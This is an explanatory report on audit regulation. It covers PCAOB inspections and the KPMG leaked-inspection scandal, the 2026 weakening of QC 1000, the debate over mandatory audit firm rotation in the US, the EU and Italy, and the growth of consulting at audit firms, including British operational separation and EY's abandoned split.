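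In an earlier study, *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), the same two researchers found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Act. These tended to be the weaker firms, and the auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might fail. Some of the benefit of inspections may therefore have come from weak firms quitting to avoid them.

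In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2020), Nemit Shroff used differences in when the board inspected foreign auditors to study the effects on the companies they audited. After the inspections, these companies raised more money from outside investors and invested more, probably because lenders and shareholders trusted their accounts more.

These studies have the usual weaknesses. An auditor who fears inspectors might issue too many warnings, and countries that kept inspectors out may have differed from the rest in ways that changed over time. But they are better evidence than any researchers have found for the bans on consulting. They also bear on whether checks work on their own, which the Gujarat experiment left open. In Lamoreaux's comparison, clients chose and paid the auditors in both groups. Checking the work apparently can improve it even when the client still hires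 the auditor, though nobody has shown that checking alone removes all the bias.

### The stolen inspection lists

Inspections work partly because auditors don't know which audits the board will choose. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing worse in inspections than its main competitors, hired Brian Sweet from the board's inspections staff. He brought confidential material with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine that year. Another inspector, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG a few months later. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and wanted a job at KPMG, leaked more lists in 2016 and 2017.

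KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review and improve the papers for the chosen audits before the inspectors came. The scheme ended in early 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it inside the firm, which then told the regulators. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In June 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams.

A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner. Courts later threw out both convictions, after an appeals court decided in a different case that a regulator's confidential information was not property under the fraud laws. The courts did not dispute that the leaks had happened.

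Congress had kept audit firms from influencing the board through its budget, but the firms could still offer its staff jobs. The Act's one-year cooling-off period applies to auditors who join their clients, not to inspectors who join audit firms. Former inspectors faced limits on representing a firm before the board, but Sweet could start work at KPMG immediately. The problem is hard to avoid because experienced auditors are the best judges of an audit, and the firms under inspection are the ones that employ them.

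### The attempt to abolish the board, and its new members

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of President Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, Project 2025, a set of conservative proposals for Trump's second term, had also recommended closing the board.

On January 30, 2026, the SEC appointed four new members to the five-member board (SEC, 2026). Only George Botic, who had been acting chairman, stayed on. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had worked at EY for 40 years and led the audits of several of its largest clients. He retired in 2019, which satisfies the five-year rule. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said he expected "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors" from the new board.

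The board's budget for 2026 was $362.1 million, down 9.4 percent from the year before. It cut the chairman's pay by 52 percent and the other members' pay by 42 percent. Botic described the budget as part of "a belt-tightening that is already underway" and expected staff numbers to fall (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). In August 2026 the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

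The SEC also began to expand its own policing of auditors and was separately reviewing the independence rules. In March 2026 it advertised for managers to run a new SOX Group, named after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, to investigate auditors and take them to court. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggested that the main responsibility for punishing auditors might be moving from the board to the SEC, although the SEC had not said so.

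### The outside reviewer that firms no longer need

The sharpest argument about the new board was over a rule called QC 1000, which the previous board adopted in May 2024 to replace quality-control standards that the profession had written before 2002. The rule requires each firm to identify what could make its audits go wrong, design controls against those risks, and report every year on how well the controls work. The SEC approved it by three votes to two. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against it, agreed that deficiency rates were "troublingly high" but thought the board had rushed the rule (Peirce, 2024).

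Firms that audited more than 100 public companies would also have needed at least one person independent of the firm to review how it judged its own quality controls. Otherwise, a firm's partners would have been judging their own supervision of audits.

The PCAOB postponed its quality-control standard, QC 1000, by a year (PCAOB, 2025), and on September 9, 2026, the new board voted unanimously to weaken it. The board dropped the outside reviewer and stopped requiring firms that do no relevant audits to design a quality-control system. It also narrowed the cases in which a firm that finds a fault in one audit must look for the same fault in others (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the changes on November 2, with the standard due to take effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

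Logothetis's reason for dropping the reviewer was that the audit firm would have chosen and paid the reviewer and could have removed them, so they might have preferred keeping the job to challenging the firm. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that Logothetis thought a real safeguard would need someone independent to control the reviewer's appointment and pay, which would be hard to arrange in a private firm.

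He was right about the incentive, but every public company also chooses and pays its auditor, so the same reasoning counts against the audit itself. The board could equally have responded by appointing the reviewers itself. Jeffrey Mahoney, who represents large investors on the board's advisory group, wrote that some form of independent challenge was "critical", and that the board had overstated the cost by assuming that a reviewer with narrow duties would be paid like a director of a large company.

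Botic voted for the package but regretted losing the reviewer altogether. The board had considered keeping the requirement for the five firms with more than 500 public audit clients. He doubted that the cost would be a serious burden for them, and he didn't think the board's economic analysis clearly supported either keeping or dropping the reviewer.

### The case for cutting back

Atkins argues that the fee that funds the board "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". Shareholders ultimately pay it, along with whatever audit firms charge to cover their compliance costs. Small firms may also leave the market. In PCAOB's *Statement on the QC 1000 Effective Date Extension*, a member of the previous board noted that the number of registered firms had fallen by 13 percent since the start of 2022. She criticized the new standard, QC 1000, for burdening inactive firms but acknowledged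 that she didn't know how much of the decline it had caused. Investors don't always lose when small auditors leave, as DeFond and Lennox found after 2002.

Reformers also say the board duplicates the SEC, which can punish auditors too. By law the board must keep its cases confidential until they end, and Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said that firms "slow roll" them to delay the bad publicity for years. Appealing to the SEC suspends the board's punishment while the appeal is pending, as one of the new members noted in PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*. These defects come from the Act, and Congress could let the board hold its cases in public without moving the work to another agency.

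Critics who call the inspections box-ticking say inspectors spend their time on missing paperwork in audits that reached the right answer. KPMG's recent results give this complaint some support, since so few of the deficiencies led a company to correct its figures. Mark Calabria, an economist on the new board, made a related complaint, saying that an inspection report that is too late, too opaque or too hard to compare "loses much of its value", as Accounting Today reported. The research suggests that inspections have changed more than paperwork, but it mostly covers earlier years, and the program could have been doing less good by 2025 than it did in 2005.

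### The suspicion that the inspectors have gone soft

Critics point to the inspection results the new board published in August 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog argued that the Big Four's fall from 20 to 8 percent was too large to believe. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent, and the odds of a drop that big by chance were about 1 in 14,000.

The reports' dates also looked odd. The board had dated all four of the previous year's reports the same day, but this time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Some firms may have used their right to dispute the drafts and persuaded the board to remove findings. In July, one law firm was telling auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge them. The article admits that its explanation is speculation about a secret process.

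Some evidence suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. Botic said in 2025, before the new members arrived, that early results pointed to another fall, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. EY credits $1 billion of spending on technology and staff. KPMG's rate fell much less than EY's, although both firms could have lobbied the same board. None of this explains why the total fell so far in one year. Unlike the year before, the board did not publish an analysis of the improvement with the results.

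Outsiders can't settle the question because the drafts are confidential. Audit committees could ask their own auditors what changed between the draft and the final report, since firms are free to tell them. Congress could probably demand the documents.

In November 2026 the board approved its strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, a further cut of about 3 percent. The budget still needed the SEC's approval. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board plans to overhaul its inspections and concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. Auditors whose carelessness causes no such harm may therefore be less likely to face enforcement.

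Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' quality-control systems, according to Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. This makes sense if one faulty system causes the same mistake in hundreds of audits. But the Act requires the board to publish deficiencies in individual audits while keeping criticism of quality control secret for at least a year. Investors could therefore learn less about audit firms even as inspectors learn more, unless the board finds another way to report its findings. The board seems aware of the problem. When it requested comments on its priorities in March, it asked what inspection reports should contain under the new approach, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

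## The debate on rotating audit firms, from 2002 on

Public inspectors check some of an auditor's work, but no American rule limits how long a company can keep the same audit firm. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) estimated that the average Fortune 1000 company had used its auditor for 22 years, and that about a tenth of these companies had kept theirs for more than 50. Congress ordered the study in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act from its investigative agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

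Firm rotation would require a company to replace its whole audit firm after a set number of years. American regulators dropped the idea in 2014, the same year the European Union adopted it.

### Replacing the partner or the whole firm

US law already makes the partner in charge of an audit step down after five years. The new partner inherits the same team, working papers and methods, so the audit loses little knowledge. But a partner who corrects a predecessor's mistake may embarrass a colleague, damage the firm's reputation and anger the client. A rival firm that takes over the audit has much less reason to protect the old auditor.

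Supporters also expect firm rotation to change how the outgoing auditor behaves before it leaves. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year from an audit and expects to keep the client for another 20 years. If it refuses to sign the audit report, it risks losing $100 million in future fees. If the law will end the engagement in three years, it risks only $15 million, and in its last year it has no future audit fees to protect. The firm also knows that a competitor will soon go through the accounts and may find any problems it let pass.

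A departing auditor may still want to please the company, though. Some people GAO interviewed thought it might focus on selling the consulting it could provide once it was no longer the auditor. Research by Causholli and colleagues on contracts that auditors still hoped to win suggests this danger is real.

A time limit might not have helped much at Enron either. Under a ten-year limit, Andersen, which audited Enron for 16 years, would have had to leave in the mid-1990s. But the next firm would have been only about halfway through its term when Enron set up the Raptors in 2000, with several more years of large fees to protect. The Raptors failed long before a third firm could have looked at them.

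### What the GAO learned in 2003

GAO surveyed the 97 audit firms with at least ten public clients and 330 of the Fortune 1000 companies, and received responses from 74 firms and about 200 companies. About 79 percent of each group thought an audit was more likely to fail in a new auditor's first years. Most of those with an opinion said a firm needs two or three years, or longer, to get to know a company. Rotation could also weaken audits in the last years of an engagement, because 59 percent of the audit firms said they would probably move their most experienced staff to other clients as the end approached.

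GAO also estimated what a change of auditor would cost a company in the first year. Suppose the old auditor's yearly audit cost $1 million. Judging by the most common survey answers, the new firm's first audit would cost 21 to 39 percent more, or between $1.21 million and $1.39 million. Three further costs come on top, each a percentage of that first-year figure:

- the audit firm's marketing, at 6 to 11 percent
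- the company's search for an auditor, at 1 to 14 percent
- the time the company's staff spend helping the new auditor understand the business, at 11 to 39 percent.

The total comes to between $1.43 million and $2.28 million, an increase of 43 to 128 percent. When GAO used all the answers instead of the most common ones, the average increase was 102 percent.

Most of the big companies whose accounts GAO checked could easily afford these increases, because they spent an average of only 0.04 percent of their operating costs on audit fees and would pay double that only once every seven or ten years. The estimates were also predictions by businesses that disliked the idea, since 85 percent of the audit firms and 92 percent of the companies thought rotation would cost more than it was worth. However, most of the investors, regulators and consumer advocates GAO interviewed thought so too, and they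 had less to lose.

The shortage of large audit firms is a more serious objection than the cost. The Big Four audited companies that accounted for 99 percent of public company sales. Among Fortune 1000 audit committee chairs whose companies used one of the four, 94 percent said they wouldn't realistically consider any other firm.

Firm rotation and the 2002 bans on non-audit services each make the other harder to comply with, because both reduce the number of audit firms a company can hire. A company in a specialized industry might have only three or four suitable firms. Rotation would exclude its current auditor, and the bans might exclude another firm that was running its internal audit, leaving one or two. Most of the audit firms expected rotation either to concentrate the market further or to leave concentration unchanged, presumably because a company that had to drop one of the Big Four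 would hire another.

Andersen's collapse gave GAO an unplanned way to test whether a new auditor finds old mistakes. In 2002, 204 of the 960 public companies in the Fortune 1000 changed auditors, mostly because of the collapse. Of these, 3.9 percent restated their accounts because of errors or fraud, compared with 1.2 percent of the companies that kept their auditor.

The gap was wider in 2001, at 10.7 percent against 2.5 percent, but the higher figure represents only three of the 28 companies that had changed auditors that year. In most cases GAO couldn't tell who had found the error, or whether the old auditor had found it before leaving. Former Andersen clients may also have already had worse accounts, or more people looking for faults in them. The figures are consistent with the idea that a fresh look finds mistakes, but they are weak evidence for it.

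GAO concluded that mandatory rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to strengthen independence, and that regulators should first spend several years watching how the 2002 reforms worked. It thought audit committees could get many of the benefits by changing firms voluntarily when they saw a reason to, but an estimated 99 percent of Fortune 1000 companies had no policy on rotating their auditors.

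The survey also asked about a fixed multi-year contract that the company couldn't cancel, which is close to what Bazerman and his coauthors had proposed. Most of the companies and their audit committee chairs, who would have lost their power to dismiss the auditor, said such a contract would have no benefit.

### The PCAOB's proposal and the House vote

The PCAOB (2011) reopened the question after the 2008 financial crisis, asking on August 16, 2011 for public comments on ways to make auditors more independent, including mandatory firm rotation. In his statement *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, the board's chairman, Doty (2011), described rotation as a "counterweight" to "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". Hanson (2011), another board member, agreed in *Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*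 that it was time to ask whether the 2002 reforms had gone far enough, but wanted the board to "proceed cautiously".

The board received more than 700 comments on mandatory rotation, and over 90 percent opposed it, according to Robert Hurt, a Virginia Republican who sponsored a bill to forbid the board from requiring it. Congress had already ruled out such a requirement for newly public companies below a certain size in the JOBS Act of 2012.

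When the House debated Hurt's bill on July 8, 2013, he said GAO had found that a new auditor's first-year costs would rise by more than 20 percent (Congressional Record, *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act*, 2013). That figure was a prediction by the audit firms GAO surveyed, not a GAO measurement.

Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the committee that handled the bill, supported it somewhat reluctantly. She said auditors had failed to warn investors about the banks' bets on housing before 2008, and she was uneasy about restricting a regulator for raising a question that Congress disliked. But she doubted that rotation would make auditors more independent, and she thought companies would get a few years of weaker audits each time they switched auditors. The committee accepted her amendment, which would have made GAO update its 2003 study now that there were ten years of experience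 with the reforms.

The Accountant reported that the House passed the bill by 321 votes to 62, with no Republican voting against it. Two weeks later, the Journal of Accountancy (2013) reported, Britain's Competition Commission proposed changes to the audit market that also left out mandatory rotation.

The bill never became law, but the board stopped pursuing rotation anyway. On February 5, 2014, Doty told the SEC that the board had no "active project" on a term limit for auditors, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won't push on audit rotation*. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*, a law firm's account, mentions substantial opposition from companies, accounting firms and audit committees. The audit committees' opposition is awkward for supporters of the 2002 Act, which had relied on those committees to protect the auditor's independence.

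### The European Union's ten-year limit

Hurt had told the House that Europe was considering rotation partly because it expected the United States to go ahead. The EU adopted rotation anyway, in a regulation that took effect in June 2016 and applies mainly to listed companies, banks and insurers. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) report in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* that the first proposal had set a limit of six years, and they call the final version "watered-down".

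EU law, as published on EUR-Lex, limits an audit firm to ten years with the same company, followed by a four-year break. Member countries can set a shorter limit. They can also let a company keep its auditor for up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender when the first period ends, or for up to 24 if the company appoints a second firm at that point and the two sign a joint report. The regulator can add two more years in exceptional cases. Individual partners must still leave an audit after seven years at most.

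The current auditor can compete in the tender, so a European company that holds one can keep its auditor for almost as long as the average Fortune 1000 company had kept its own in 2003. An auditor in its eighth or ninth year also has a strong reason to please the company, because its next ten years of fees depend on winning the tender.

Other parts of the regulation respond to objections that Americans had raised. The outgoing firm must give its successor access to the detailed reports it wrote for the audit committee, so that less knowledge is lost in the change. In a tender, the audit committee must propose at least two candidates and explain its preference. The company may not run the tender in a way that excludes firms that earn less than 15 percent of the audit fees such companies pay in the country, though it doesn't have to choose one.

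### The cap on non-audit fees

The EU also capped how much an auditor can earn from a client for permitted non-audit services, a step that Congress and the SEC had avoided. Once an auditor has sold such services to a client for three years in a row, the fees for them can't exceed 70 percent of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

Suppose a company pays its auditor €2.0 million, €2.2 million and €2.4 million for three successive audits. In the fourth year, the auditor can charge at most €1.54 million for other services, which is 70 percent of the €2.2 million average. A company that wants €2 million of advice must buy at least €460,000 of it elsewhere. The calculation includes fees from the company's parent and subsidiaries but excludes services that the law requires.

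If Enron had paid Andersen a steady $25 million a year for its audits, the cap would have been $17.5 million, below the $27 million that Andersen earned from other work. But the cap doesn't limit the audit fee itself, and it rises as the audit fee rises.

Another rule limits how long an audit firm can depend on a single client. If one company provides more than 15 percent of the firm's total fees for three years in a row, the firm must discuss the risk with the company's audit committee, which considers whether another firm should review the audit. If the share stays that high, the firm can continue as auditor for at most two more years. The rule guards against a small firm relying on one big client. It would not have applied to Enron, whose fees were a tiny share of Andersen's revenue.

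The EU's list of banned services is also longer than the American one. It includes preparing tax returns and giving tax advice, although countries may allow both if the effect on the accounts is immaterial.

### What happened in Italy

Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, so researchers have studied rotation there more than anywhere else. In the period they examined, Italian companies appointed an auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years.

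Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, concluded that the Italian evidence doesn't support rotation. New auditors worked 17 percent more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16 percent less. They then raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. American audit firms had told GAO in a survey that they would charge for the extra work at the start. They seem to have been wrong about the timing but right that rotation costs companies more. Reported profits were also less reliable in the three years after a change of auditor than later in the engagement.

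Another study of Italy gives supporters of rotation their best evidence. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, reasoned that an auditor can have its contract renewed after its first and second terms but not after its third. If the hope of renewal makes auditors lenient, they should become stricter in the final three-year term. Two measures of how cautiously companies reported their profits showed this pattern. Investors also seemed to trust the profits more in that term.

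Both studies found better audits later in the engagement, though their conclusions and explanations differ. An Italian auditor in its eighth year knows the company well and has no prospect of renewal, and either could improve the audit. Learning probably isn't the whole explanation, since most of GAO's respondents said it takes about two or three years, and the auditors in the 2016 study became stricter only after six. But if losing the prospect of renewal improves audits, Italy's three-year terms are a poor design, because the auditor can hope for renewal through most of the nine years. A single long term without renewal would fit the finding better, though none of these studies tested one.

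Horton and colleagues asked whether changing the firm adds anything when partners already rotate. They used data up to 2012 from Italy, which from 2006 limited partners to six years and firms to nine. When a new partner took over, signs that companies had adjusted their profits fell by 26 to 36 percent, depending on the measure. Changing the firm brought no further improvement. Over the whole sample, share prices responded more closely to reported profits after a change of partner and less closely after a change of firm, so investors apparently saw the first as beneficial and the second as harmful.

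Horton and colleagues point out that new partners in Italy may have corrected their predecessors' mistakes, instead of covering for them, because they knew a rival firm would arrive within nine years. If so, the Italian result is a weaker argument for the American policy of rotating only partners than it appears. A study of American companies by Gipper, Hail and Leuz found no improvement when partners changed, which is what one would expect if partner rotation works only when firms rotate too. The Italian data can't show whether partner rotation works alone, because Italy had no period in which partners rotated and firms didn't.

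### Why the evidence is hard to compare

Horton and colleagues describe inconsistent results from studies of firm rotation in South Korea, in Italy and among former Andersen clients in the United States. Governments have also disagreed about whether to require rotation. By 2003 Brazil required it for public companies and Singapore for local banks, while Spain and Canada had tried it and dropped it. Spanish and Canadian regulators told GAO that the reasons for dropping it included its cost and the fact that it had already succeeded in increasing competition between audit firms.

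The EU's rotation rule will be difficult to judge on its own because the same regulation also brought in tenders, the fee cap and a longer list of banned services. A comparison of audits before and after 2016 can't show which of these changes made a difference. The Italian results don't transfer easily either, because Italy's nine-year limit is much stricter than one that a tender can extend to 20 years.

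The evidence so far is against rotating firms to improve ordinary audits. Rotation raised audit fees in Italy, while the improvement in quality is uncertain and may come from changing the partner rather than the firm. After the EU had adopted its rule, Cameran and Pettinicchio reviewed several countries' experience and also concluded that researchers had not shown that the benefits outweigh the costs.

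But most of these studies compare different years at companies under the same rule, so they would miss any extra care that auditors take every year because they know a successor is coming. Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. GAO noted that a single failure at a company like Enron can greatly harm investors. Rotation might be worth its cost if it prevented one such failure in a decade, and a study of profits at ordinary Italian companies would be very unlikely to detect that.

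## How consulting returned and what separation inside one firm achieved

The 2002 bans cover only a firm's own audit clients, so the big audit firms could still sell consulting to everyone else. According to *Advisory Services Rise Again at Large Audit Firms*, all but one of the Big Five had sold or spun off their consulting arms by the early 2000s, partly because consulting was growing faster than auditing and the difference caused friction among the partners. Those firms later built new consulting arms.

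### Consulting for companies that someone else audits

After 2010 the Big Four's consulting revenue more than doubled, while their audit revenue grew by 24 percent. Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Test Audit Safeguards as Consultancy Booms* reported worldwide advisory fees of more than $77 billion in a single year, compared with nearly $53 billion for audits. Growth has slowed since. In the year to June 2026, PwC earned $25.8 billion from advisory work, $20.5 billion from audits and $13.9 billion from tax, according to The Irish Times' *PwC revenue growth trails Deloitte and EY* (2026). Its advisory revenue grew by 3 percent that year, and its tax revenue grew fastest, at 6.3 percent.

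Most of the growth in consulting since 2002 has come from companies that the firm doesn't audit, as *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?* notes. Few firms publish the split, but Deloitte's Irish business does. The Irish Times' *Deloitte Ireland's revenues rise 10% to €614m* (2026) reported that it took in about €614 million in the year to May 2026, including €433.2 million from companies it didn't audit and just over €23 million from audit clients for services other than audits. About 95 percent of its non-audit revenue came from companies it didn't audit. In 1999, the largest American firms earned roughly four-fifths of their consulting revenue from such companies. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ireland also applies the EU's fee cap and longer list of bans.

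An accounting firm that sells consulting mostly to companies audited by other firms avoids most of the self-review that worried Congress, but it has to choose whether each large company will be an audit client or a consulting client. Before the bans, Sprint paid Ernst & Young about 25 times as much for other work as for its audit. If the rules today barred an auditor from most of that other work, a firm that cared only about revenue would drop the audit and keep the consulting.

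The company then has fewer auditors to choose from. If one of the Big Four audits the company and the other three all do work for it that an auditor may not do, it can't switch to any of them until one gives up its contract. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in June 2026 that he had just heard directors of one company complain that the independence rules left them no choice of auditor.

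Steven Harris, then a PCAOB board member, warned in 2014 that growing consulting practices could also distract firms from auditing and lead them to judge their people by revenue, according to Accounting Today's *Governance and leadership dynamics in accounting firms needs scrutiny*. A client-by-client ban on consulting does not address this risk, because the same executives still decide how much the firm invests in each business.

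### What firms have paid for selling banned services

In 2019 PwC paid $7.9 million to settle an SEC case about its independence. The SEC found that PwC had helped design and install software connected with one audit client's financial reporting, and had made decisions that belonged to the client's managers. It also found that PwC had done other work for 15 audit clients without giving their audit committees enough information to judge whether it was acceptable. The partner in charge of the software work paid $25,000, and the SEC suspended him from practicing before it for at least four years.

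KPMG paid $8.2 million in 2014 over services it had provided to affiliates of its audit clients. It had done bookkeeping for affiliates. It had also hired a man who had just retired from a senior job at one of them and lent him back to do the same work, so the auditor was in effect employing one of the affiliate's managers.

These sums are small for such firms. PwC's worldwide revenue in 2026 was almost $7 million an hour, and much of what both firms paid was fees they shouldn't have earned and had to return. EY was banned from taking new audit clients for six months over its alliance with PeopleSoft. That was probably a stronger warning to the other firms, because they couldn't have covered a ban by setting money aside for fines.

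Enforcement cases are also rare. In 2021 the SEC's Miami office wrote to the Big Four and some smaller firms asking about services that might have compromised their independence, including work for fees that depended on the result. Francine McKenna, who writes The Dig and once worked on independence compliance at PwC, says that investigations of banned tax services have typically "died quietly". Enforcement can't start until someone notices a possible violation, and the firm itself usually decides which category a project belongs in.

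### The British rules for a ring-fenced audit practice

Britain has tried a stronger kind of separation. Carillion, a construction and services company audited by KPMG, collapsed in January 2018. The government commissioned reviews of the audit market in response to this and other failures. The Competition and Markets Authority complained in 2019 that firms "whose main business is not in audit" were carrying out the audits. It proposed operational separation, in which a firm runs its audit and consulting businesses separately but keeps both.

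The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, first published the rules in July 2020. Its *Operational Separation* (2024) sets out the current version, which applies to the Big Four's British audit practices.

Each practice has an audit board. Its chair and most of its members must be independent of the firm and of the companies it audits. The firm's senior partner appoints the head of audit but must consult the board first. The board can object to the choice and can later seek that person's removal.

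A committee made up only of these outsiders oversees how the firm pays and promotes audit partners. The firm must reward high-quality work above all and cut the pay of partners whose audits are poor. It may not reward anyone in the audit practice for passing sales to the rest of the firm. American rules are looser, since they let a firm consider whether an audit partner met sales goals. The outsiders oversee the design of the process, as one of the regulator's officials explained in the FRC's *In Conversation* (2024), but they do not set anyone's pay.

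The financial rules aim to stop one side of the firm from subsidising the other year after year. Suppose a firm's audit practice makes a profit of £150 million, but the audit partners take home £200 million. The consultants are then paying £50 million toward the auditors' incomes, which gives the auditors a reason to protect the consulting business. The audit practice might also be unable to survive alone. The FRC tolerates such a gap in an unusual year, but if the gap persists, the firm must agree on a plan to close it.

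The FRC's version is milder than the competition authority's proposal, which would have ended profit-sharing between auditors and consultants. Under the FRC's version, they may still be partners in one firm, as long as each group's total share of the profits matches what it brought in.

Auditors often need specialists, for example to check a pension estimate or a tax provision. These specialists can stay in the consulting business, but the audit practice must pay what an unrelated firm would charge for their work. Most firms had never properly priced this help, and working out the prices was one of the hardest parts of the change.

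Audit work must make up at least 75 percent of the audit practice's revenue. The rest can include permitted services for companies the firm audits, so the separation reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it. Each practice must also produce its own profit and loss account, which lets outsiders see whether auditing covers its costs.

### What the regulator has reported since

All four firms met the 2024 deadline, according to the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024). The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) judged them "materially compliant" for their 2025 financial years. But the FRC fully assessed only two of them. The other two certified their own compliance under a trial in which the FRC reviews two firms a year.

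At each of the four firms, at least 89 percent of the audits inspected needed no more than limited improvements, for the second year running. The FRC counts better audits among the "positive outcomes" of separation. Its figures don't establish that separation improved the audits, because new quality-management standards, tougher supervision and heavy spending by the firms came in the same years.

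BDO and Forvis Mazars, the next two firms, are a rough comparison because neither had to separate, though both set up some form of audit board. Only half of BDO's inspected audits passed in each of the last two years, while results at Forvis Mazars have improved over five years despite a recent dip. Two firms are too few to tell whether full separation would have helped BDO, but the results suggest that an audit board alone does not guarantee good audits.

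Separation has not ended breaches of independence. Across all the firms, inspectors found problems in 36 percent of the inspections that covered ethics and independence, down from 53 percent a year earlier. EY also had to correct severe weaknesses in how it complied with rotation requirements and handled whistleblowing.

The fullest review of the policy is *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), by the Centre for Public Interest Audit (CPIA), a British think tank. It calls the policy a success on its own terms, but bases this mainly on conversations with the firms and the outsiders on their audit boards, who have an interest in saying that it works. Some of those outsiders were more cautious and said their influence "should not be overstated". CPIA thinks the boards have a clearer link to better audits than the ring fence does, and accepts that nobody can isolate the effect of either.

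Audit committees told the regulator in 2024 that they had barely noticed the change, although they had earlier worried about losing access to specialists. Board members also told CPIA that some audit practices were outperforming the rest of their firms. If that lasts, it weakens the argument that auditing needs consulting profits to survive.

The legal basis is the weakest part. The firms adopted the rules voluntarily. The government had promised to give a new regulator the power to impose them and, if necessary, to force a complete split, but in January 2026 it abandoned the bill that would have done so. The FRC can still publish an unfavourable assessment, but it lacks the specific power it wanted to make a firm keep its audit practice separate.

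### Why EY did not split

EY planned to go further and split into two unrelated companies. The idea, called Project Everest, arose inside the firm in 2021, when consulting was booming, and EY's global leaders approved it in September 2022. The consulting company would have sold shares on the stock market, while the audit business remained a partnership.

The motive for EY's proposed split was mainly commercial. Consultants who no longer shared a firm with Apple's auditors could have sold Apple any service. Carmine Di Sibio, EY's global chief executive, promoted the split as a way to free both sides from the conflict-of-interest rules, according to The Irish Times' *EY scraps break-up plan after months of internal dissent* (2023).

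The tax practice caused the worst dispute. It earned $11.3 billion a year and had about 3,500 partners, and its work didn't fit neatly into either auditing or consulting. A tax partner might file one company's return, plan another's merger and help auditors check the tax figures of a third. Under the original plan, most tax advisers would have joined the consulting company, leaving a smaller group to support the auditors.

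EY had already assigned all but about 100 of these tax partners when its American firm objected in March 2023. The American firm's leaders wanted the audit business to keep more of them, with good reason, because a multinational's tax bill depends on estimates that are among the hardest figures to audit. Bloomberg Law's *EY Tax Practice Caught in Crosshairs in Battle for Firm's Future* (2023) adds that European rules already prohibit most tax work for audit clients. The American audit business therefore probably had more to lose than its European counterparts from giving up its tax partners.

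The quarrel was also about money. Quartz reported that American executives wanted the auditors to have a larger share of a lucrative business. Outsiders can't easily separate this motive from the concern about quality, because the same tax partners would have brought both expertise and income.

The Americans also doubted that the remaining firm would be strong enough financially to maintain the quality of its audits. The price investors would pay for a consulting company had fallen, and borrowing had become more expensive. EY is a network of national firms, so the plan needed approval country by country, and it couldn't work without the American firm, the largest in the network. Julie Boland, who ran that firm, called a pause in March, and EY abandoned the plan on April 11. It had spent $600 million, half of that on its own staff's work, according to International Tax Review's *This week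 in tax*.

After a completed split, auditors would have had no consulting fees to consider, whereas they still do under the American bans and the British ring fence. But they would have depended more on audit fees from the same clients and would have had to hire outside specialists. The FRC gave similar reasons for not going as far as a split, and added that an audit practice is more resilient inside a larger business.

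A split may not last, either, because an audit-only firm can start consulting again within a few years unless a law or contract prevents it. Andersen separated from its main consulting business, now Accenture, in 2000, but that year it still earned more from Enron for other work than for the audit. Most of the other large firms also sold their consulting businesses and then hired new consultants.

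### The rules loosen, from 2020

The SEC relaxed its independence rules in October 2020. Previously, if two companies had the same owner, such as an investment fund, the auditor of one generally could not sell the other services banned for audit clients, even if both companies were a small part of the fund. After the change, the restriction applied only if both were important to the fund. The SEC also exempted auditors' student loans from the rules on borrowing from clients, and shortened the period before an American company's first sale of shares during which its auditor must have met the SEC's standards.

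These changes mostly removed technical violations that had little to do with bias, and the main list of banned services stayed the same. The new exception for companies with a common owner is more debatable, because an audit firm may want to please a fund that controls a lot of consulting work. The SEC's tone then changed with its leadership, and within about a year two of its senior accountants were warning that fast-growing advisory arms threatened independence (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Auditor Independence as Firms’ Advisory Work Booms*, 2021).

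The SEC's approach changed again under the second Trump administration. Hohl, a retired EY partner, said in December 2025 that nothing was "in the works to loosen the independence rule" but that he wanted to check whether it still suited current business. By July 2026 he had described three steps, according to CAQ's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). The SEC's staff would first update their published answers to common questions, then work with the PCAOB on its rules, and finally might revise the SEC's own rules. A proposal to revise the SEC's rules could not come before 2027.

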